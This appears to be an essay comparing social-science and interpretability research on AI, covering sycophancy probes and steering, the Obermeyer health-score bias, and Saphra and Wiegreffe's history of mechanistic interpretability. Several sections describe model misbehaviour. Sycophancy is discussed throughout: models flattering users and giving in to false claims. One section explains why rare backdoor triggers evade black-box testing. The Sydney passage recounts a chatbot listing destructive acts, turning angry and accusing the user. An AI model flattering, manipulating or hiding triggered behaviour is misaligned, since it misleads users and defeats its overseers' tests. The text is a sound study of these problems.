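In Gemma, a probe trained on one kind of sycophancy, opinion or factual, detects the other almost as well, while in Llama it loses much of its accuracy. Steering showed the same difference between the models, which makes it less likely that the probes had found only a correlation. Using a separate steering vector for each kind in Llama cut the lowest achievable rate of opinion sycophancy from 14% to 7%, and of factual sycophancy from 11% to 9%. Baez and colleagues acknowledge that differences between their two sets of examples may have contributed to the separation.

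*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues instead that sycophancy and lying share a circuit. The two views are compatible, since repeating a claim that the model represents as false resembles lying, whereas praise need not involve a falsehood.

A direction that controls sycophancy may not be the one that normally produces it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) tested this in a small Qwen model in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*. Steering with the persona vector lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and a compact circuit carried nearly all of the effect. They then took the model's activations under a sycophantic instruction and replaced only the part along the vector with its value under the opposite instruction. This accounted for less than a third of the change in behaviour that the full instruction produced. For refusal, by contrast, restoring the part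 along a single direction recovered 94% of the signal that the researchers had removed. Sycophancy in this model apparently depends on much more than the persona vector captures.

### The two approaches side by side

| | Studies of users | Studies of internals |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers measure | Endorsements, and people's beliefs and intentions afterwards | Activations, and how the output changes when researchers alter them |
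| What counts as harm | Someone becomes surer of being right and less willing to repair a conflict | The model gives in to a false claim, adopts an opinion or flatters |
| What a company could fix | Training signals, release tests and the use of ratings | The activations, during training or while the model writes |
| What they would miss | Which internal part produces the behaviour, and what else a fix changes | That people prefer the behaviour, and what it does to their relationships |

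A persona vector might have helped stop the April update. OpenAI could have projected the new model's activations onto a sycophancy vector and compared the results with the old model's, which might have given the uneasy testers a number to cite. Nobody has published such a test of that update. Somebody would first have had to decide that sycophancy was worth measuring, and OpenAI could then also have caught it with ordinary prompts, such as the Reddit posts. Monitoring activations would be most useful when a model's answers look acceptable despite a problem in its internals.

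Research on internals has one clear advantage for repairing sycophancy. The critical chatbot in the live chat found fault with everyone, which would make it a poor adviser to people who had behaved well. Vennemeyer and colleagues' results suggest that a developer could reduce false agreement and leave true agreement mostly alone. They showed this mainly for sums and simple facts, where the model had the right answer. A quarrel between sisters has no such answer, so it is uncertain whether the model represents true and false agreement separately there.

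The internal studies also take their definition of sycophancy from outside the model. Someone writes the description used to build a persona vector, and another language model rates answers against that description. Baez and colleagues used GPT-5 to label their conversations, and a human checker agreed with 88% of the labels in a sample. If the description mentions only agreement and praise, the vector may miss cases where a model reassures a user who feels guilty by disagreeing with them. Vennemeyer and colleagues list emotional validation among the forms of sycophancy they did not study, and it is close to what Cheng and colleagues found to affect people.

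Researchers could connect the two approaches by repeating the live chat experiment with a steered model. One group would discuss a conflict with the ordinary chatbot and another with a steered version of it. The steered version would also be a more realistic comparison than the artificially harsh chatbot. If it scored lower on sycophancy but left people just as sure they were right as the ordinary chatbot did, the vector would have failed to capture the part of the behaviour that influences them.

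## What each approach can and cannot explain

Some social scientists argue that even complete knowledge of a model's internals would leave its effects unexplained, while some interpretability researchers argue that nobody can establish a model's safety just by watching it work. Both claims are easier to judge once it is clear exactly what needs explaining. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give a class of 50 one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final and gets the A. Her good work helps explain her own grade, but it can't explain why nobody else got an A, because the teacher would have given only one however well the class wrote.

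### Seeing a model and knowing its effects

People who want to hold a system to account often ask to see inside it. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford set out ten limits of transparency and question whether seeing inside a system, even if someone managed it, would be enough to know how it works and govern it.

Anyone could add up the points in Pennsylvania's sentencing score, but Pruss found that almost no judge looked at the result. Publishing more about the formula would not have revealed that. X's published weights are a weaker example of the limits of disclosure. Many readers wrongly concluded from them that one report cancels 468 likes, but X corrected the mistake by providing more information about what the weights multiply.

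Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) trace such problems to abstraction, the programmer's habit of treating part of a system as a box with defined inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. They argue that designers make an abstraction error when they ignore the social context on which fairness depends, and they name five traps that result from this error. The examples in the table are about an imaginary school that uses software to flag pupils who may drop out.

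| Trap | What the designer overlooks | At the school |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | People and procedures outside the model also determine whether the outcome is fair | The software flags pupils evenly, but staff telephone only the parents who speak English |
| Portability | A tool made for one setting may mislead or do harm in another | A model trained in a city treats absences at harvest time as a warning sign |
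| Formalism | A formula leaves out much of what people mean by fairness | The designer equalises the flagging rates, but parents want a chance to object |
| Ripple effect | People and organisations change in response to the tool | Teachers stop recording short absences to spare pupils a flag |
| Solutionism | The best remedy may not involve technology | A later bus would keep more pupils in school |

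An interpretability researcher who examined the school's model could find out how heavily it weights absences, and might then wonder whether the harvest affects attendance. The telephone calls, the parents' wishes, the teachers' record-keeping and the bus timetable are not in the model.

The traps are more useful as a checklist than as a theory, because a critic can describe almost any failure afterwards as neglected context. Abstraction is also hard to avoid. De Troya and colleagues (2025) point out that it lets developers divide a complex problem into manageable pieces, and that some detail is always lost when information passes between disciplines. Social scientists leave things out too, but an omission does harm only if the missing detail would change the answer. Lebovitz and colleagues did not examine any model weights when they explained why three radiology departments used their tools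 differently, and their account lost little by it.

*Science and Technology Studies*, an online text, warns that components that seem fair separately can form an unfair system. Suppose an employer screens written applications with one model and video interviews with another, and each model passes exactly half of the men and half of the women. Of 100 men, the same 50 pass both models, but of 100 women, only 20 pass both. The employer shortlists 50 men and 20 women, although each model passes both sexes at the same rate. An analyst with both models and the applicants' data could calculate this easily, but would first have to learn from outside the models that the employer uses them together.

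### A health score that predicted cost

American health systems offer extra nursing and more appointments to patients with complex needs. This help is expensive, so they use software to decide who should get it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used commercial program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, cites an industry estimate that tools of this class score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

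The researchers obtained records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The program calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims. Scores above the 97th percentile put patients forward for the extra help automatically, and those above the 55th prompted their doctors to consider it. The researchers defined an absence of bias as

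*E[Y | R, white] = E[Y | R, Black]*

where *R* is the score, *Y* is an outcome such as health, and *E* is the average. If the equation holds for health, white and Black patients with the same score are on average equally ill. It did not hold. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 18% of the people in the programme, so someone who compared only these shares would have missed the problem and might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

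The bias arose because the developers trained the program to predict a patient's future cost as a stand-in for the patient's need for care. But Smart and Kasirzadeh report that care for a Black patient cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. This gap doesn't appear in the overall averages because Black patients in the sample had more chronic illnesses (1.9 against 1.2) and therefore cost more ($8,442 against $7,540).

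A hypothetical model that predicts cost perfectly shows how the bias arises. Suppose each chronic condition adds $1,800 to a patient's annual cost, and Black patients cost $1,800 less than equally ill white patients.

| Chronic conditions | White patient's cost | Black patient's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $8,400 | $6,600 |
| 4 | $10,200 | $8,400 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $10,200 |

With a cut-off of $10,000, a white patient qualifies with four conditions, but a Black patient needs five. Greater accuracy could not help, because the model's predictions are already perfect.

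Smart and Kasirzadeh argue that an explanation of the model alone would probably highlight cost but would leave out why Black patients cost less. Their own explanation includes a history of exclusion, poor access to care and too little investment in health care for Black communities. They call this kind of explanation socio-structural because it explains a model's output partly by the social structures around it.

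They are right that no study of the program could have supplied this part of the explanation. But other parts came from the program's training, where it learned to predict cost, and from the hospital's records, which showed that equally ill Black patients cost less. A developer who knew only these two facts could already see that cost was a bad target.

The social explanation matters when the developer chooses a new target to replace cost. People with poor access to doctors also receive fewer diagnoses, so counting diagnosed conditions could still understate their needs. A developer who knows that access is the underlying problem is probably more likely to check for this than one who knows only that cost was a poor target.

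The study is also a strong argument for giving auditors technical access. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that outside auditors can document a disparity, but can only guess at its mechanism without the training data, the prediction method and the objective function (the quantity that training optimises). They had this information about the health program, along with records of what later happened to patients, and identified the mechanism by statistical analysis, without looking for circuits or doing fieldwork.

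### Making a social explanation testable

Smart and Kasirzadeh also imagine a hiring model that deducts 0.1 points for each year of a career gap. In their example, 40% of female candidates have gaps averaging 2.5 years, and 10% of male candidates have gaps averaging one year. The average deduction per candidate is therefore

*women: 0.4 × 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.10*

*men: 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01*

An engineer could read the deduction from the model and count the career gaps in the applications. The social explanation is that women do more of the childcare. Smart and Kasirzadeh propose remedies including a cap on the points for continuous experience, more training examples of successful executives with gaps, and human review of candidates who rank low mainly because of a gap. These remedies change the model or the company's procedures, so the social explanation guides a technical repair.

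Another part of the example is less convincing. The model does not use where candidates live, and Smart and Kasirzadeh think this disadvantages women whose family duties limit them to jobs near home. But leaving out location does not by itself lower anyone's score. The limits on these women's choices would have to affect something the model does use, such as years of leadership experience. A socio-structural explanation that omits this step is hard to refute. Smart and Kasirzadeh accept that good socio-structural explanations require sociological expertise and do not help in every case.

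In a 2020 comment that Stoyanovich and Wood also reprint, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus recommend spelling out the steps with causal models, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each variable to any variable it influences. In their example, a person's country of origin affects both their religion and their chance of getting a visa. Researchers usually cannot tell from records of past decisions whether religion also directly affects the chance of a visa, because several diagrams may fit the same data. To choose between the diagrams, they need experiments and expert knowledge, including qualitative work in the social sciences.

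In the hiring example, researchers could draw arrows from childcare to commuting distance, from distance to leadership experience, and from experience to the score. They could then check whether women with young children have less leadership experience where suitable jobs are far away. If they do not, the explanation is probably wrong. An ethnographer who had interviewed such women might also know of a causal link the researchers had left out.

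### Faults that leave no trace in use

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Suppose the trigger turns up by chance in one conversation in ten million. Auditors who test 100,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of encountering it:

*1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)¹⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01*

If the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, the trigger will appear in about ten of them. Researchers who study use would have to find those ten and recognise what linked them, and they could do so only after the model was in use. If whoever planted the backdoor chose a secret phrase and has not yet used it, the records may contain no sign of it.

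Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, doubt that black-box tests alone can detect backdoors. They also argue that interpretability is necessary to fully establish that a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. Alignment depends on what the model optimises for, and two models that optimise for different things could give the same answers on every test.

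The argument gives good reason not to rely on tests alone, but much less reason to think that interpretability can make up for what tests miss. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still largely cannot credibly claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, even when its weights are public. A developer can still use both methods, and the paper notes that Anthropic analysed internal activations during a 2025 safety audit of Claude.

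Orgad and colleagues also criticise the state of interpretability research and propose judging studies by whether they are actionable, meaning that their findings lead someone to make a decision outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They want researchers to specify that decision and test whether it helps. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable.

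They also cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. But they describe some successes too. One team traced which demonstrations had helped or harmed a robot's learning, and matched or beat the best previous results with a third of the training data. Another extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

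Most interpretability methods also need access to a model's weights and activations, which the companies with the most powerful models often keep private. Outside researchers can still study people using these models.

Orgad and colleagues want methods that outperform simpler alternatives, work on more than one model and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. For explanations meant to help users, they usually want trials with people, because earlier research suggests that explanations do not reliably improve performance. Jabbour and colleagues' study of heatmaps was one such trial. An interpretability researcher who accepts this standard will therefore sometimes have to study how people use explanations.

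One claim made for interpretability, that standard evaluations detect failures but cannot explain their origins, is too strong. Obermeyer and colleagues explained the origin of a failure using the program's objective and its patients' records. Interpretability has a clearer advantage when faulty behaviour emerged from training without anyone explicitly choosing it, as sycophancy may have done.

Some researchers reject the demand for practical results. The computer scientist David Bau defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues, who discuss his view, agree that such work has value and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible.

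### Are field studies too small, local and slow?

A sceptic might reply that watching and interviewing people is not much of an alternative. Lebovitz and colleagues observed 40 radiologists in one hospital, and Pruss interviewed 23 people in one state. The size of a sample matters more for some conclusions than for others. If 10% of radiologists have a certain habit, the chance that a random sample of 40 includes at least one of them is

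*1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.985*

If only 1% of users have a habit, a random sample of 40 people has about a 33% chance of including one of them. A small study is therefore good at discovering fairly common practices but likely to miss rare ones. It cannot measure precisely how common either is, particularly since the people in field studies are seldom a random sample. Some studies of use are much larger. Chatterji and colleagues classified about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages, but their method did not let them ask users what a message was for.

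Social-science findings from a hospital in one country may not hold in another, and the same is true of interpretability findings from one neural network. For example, Baez and colleagues found that probes for sycophancy transferred well between opinions and facts in Gemma but much less well in Llama. Researchers in both fields have to repeat their work in new settings before they generalise.

Field studies are also slow. Gauthier and colleagues finished their experiment on X in September 2023 and published it in 2026, after X had replaced its ranking system. An analysis of the old ranker's internals would have been just as outdated. The experiment suggested that people keep following accounts they found through an algorithm, and this finding may remain true for longer because it does not depend on one version of the software.

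The timing of field studies is harder to defend, because researchers can observe how people use a system only once it is in use, and by then it may have done harm. Smart and Kasirzadeh similarly note that failures in health care are often discovered only afterwards. A trial with written case descriptions, like the one by Jabbour and colleagues, can take place before a hospital buys a model, but it cannot show what habits staff will develop over months of use.

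Researchers can also study a workplace before it adopts the software. Before Virginia introduced a score that penalised youth, its legislators could have asked judges how they sentenced young offenders. The designers could have learned from the answers where judges would resist the score.

### Reading a chatbot as a partner in conversation

In *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024) propose that anthropologists and interpretability researchers study language models together. They illustrate this with a February 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, internally named Sydney. The chatbot produced a declaration of love that Roose later described as coming "out of nowhere".

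Jones and colleagues analysed the transcript as linguistic anthropologists analyse human talk, studying the words without making assumptions about inner states. According to politeness theory, the preferred response to a question is an answer, and someone who does not give one should soften the refusal with an apology or a reason. The chatbot's replies followed this rule. When Roose asked for its internal name, the reply contained an apology and an explanation that the name was confidential. Roose often broke the rule by ignoring the chatbot's questions.

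A list of destructive acts twice appeared on Roose's screen and then vanished, and he pressed for more. Researchers who study conversation call an attempt to correct a source of trouble a repair, and rejecting another speaker's repair often starts an argument. In keeping with this pattern, the chatbot's messages became angry and accused Roose of manipulating it.

After Roose apologised, the conversation recovered for a while. Then the chatbot asked whether it could tell him a secret, a common way to get permission to change the subject, and declared its love for him. Roose had been asking for secrets and professing friendship since the beginning, so Jones and colleagues consider the declaration hasty but reasonable as a continuation of the conversation. They also point out that the chatbot reused Roose's phrasing, as people do when they quarrel or flirt. After he called the situation "pretty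 weird", the chatbot repeated most of his sentence but replaced "weird" with "normal".

This description is more informative than calling the output a hallucination. But Jones and colleagues admit that their interpretation of why the declaration appeared is "conjectural" because they could not inspect the model. They also chose a conversation that was already famous for going wrong. Someone who knows the ending can usually find earlier remarks that seem to lead to it, but the same remarks might have seemed to lead just as naturally to a polite refusal.

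Roose took the disappearance of the lists for a safety override. If a separate filter deleted them, he may still have experienced something like a repair, but the language model did not carry one out. The anthropological reading would then describe the conversation well but reveal little about the model's internals.

Researchers with access to such a chatbot could test the interpretation by running the conversation many times with and without Roose's professions of friendship and counting the declarations of love. This test needs only the chatbot's outputs. If removing the friendly remarks made no difference, that would be evidence against the interpretation. If it did make a difference, researchers with access to the model's internals could use activation patching to look for the components that carried the effect.

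Anthropologists can also suggest features of language that engineers might not think to look for. Jones and colleagues mention languages whose grammar requires speakers to indicate how they know what they report, for instance whether they saw it or heard it from someone else. A probe could test whether a model trained on such a language represents the source of a claim separately from the claim itself. If so, developers might be able to use that representation to help make chatbots more transparent about where their information comes from.

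### Interpretability as a social practice

Interpretability researchers have careers, funders and shared habits, so social scientists can study them as they study radiologists or judges. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a short history of the field based on its publications and its researchers' public statements, and identifies four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The last two columns apply these meanings to two invented studies.

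| Meaning | What it includes | A 2017 probe study by language researchers | A circuit study by newcomers from AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model | No | Yes |
| Broad technical | Any research on a model's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by members of the mechanistic community | No | Yes |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes | Yes |

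The ambiguity affects counts such as the one by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who found only 23 publications from 2024 under the term. Searching for the term can miss publications that use the same methods under another name.

By 2016, researchers in natural language processing were already examining the internals of neural networks by using probes and studying individual neurons. They held their first workshop on the subject in 2018. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work on image models from the heatmaps then common in computer vision. When he and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, other researchers were already pursuing similar aims with similar methods.

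Many newcomers came from outside the field and joined because they feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. They shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed publication because it might speed up dangerous research. Many language researchers did not know about these discussions, and many of the newcomers did not know the older literature. Popular guides to the subject often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. One influential guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two other teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

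The older researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were rediscovering existing methods. But the newcomers also brought energy and millions of dollars in grants, and many established researchers adopted the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe are part of this history, and both later co-authored the paper on actionability with Orgad. The two sort researchers into communities partly by professional networks, which involves judgement. Their evidence for the overlap in methods is stronger, because anyone can check the dates of the papers.

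This history helps explain which questions researchers ask. Those worried about catastrophe have reason to look for deception and backdoors, while those trained in linguistics are more likely to look for grammar. But the history does not show that either group's answers are wrong. If patching a component restores a model's correct answer, that result does not depend on who funded the experiment.

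Social arrangements can still affect how reliable the answers are. Critics of early probing studies showed that many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Suppose a probe identifies nouns with 90% accuracy in a trained model and 88% accuracy on random embeddings. The small difference suggests that most of the accuracy comes from what the probe learned, rather than from what the model learned. A newcomer who has not read the older papers may leave out the test on random embeddings and overstate what the probe found.

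Incentives can have a similar effect on a whole literature. Suppose researchers test 100 proposed mechanisms, of which 20 are real, and publish the ones that pass. If 80% of the real mechanisms and 10% of the false ones pass, they will publish 16 correct findings and eight false ones, so a third of the published findings will be wrong. If a better control reduces the share of false mechanisms that pass to 2% without rejecting more real ones, only about 9% of the published findings will be wrong. Orgad and colleagues report that reviewers reward new methods and often do not require comparisons with simpler ones, which gives researchers little reason to run such controls.

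A social study can give readers reason to trust a body of work more or less, and can suggest which checks the researchers behind it tend to omit. It cannot identify which published mechanisms are false, because that requires running the missing controls on the models.
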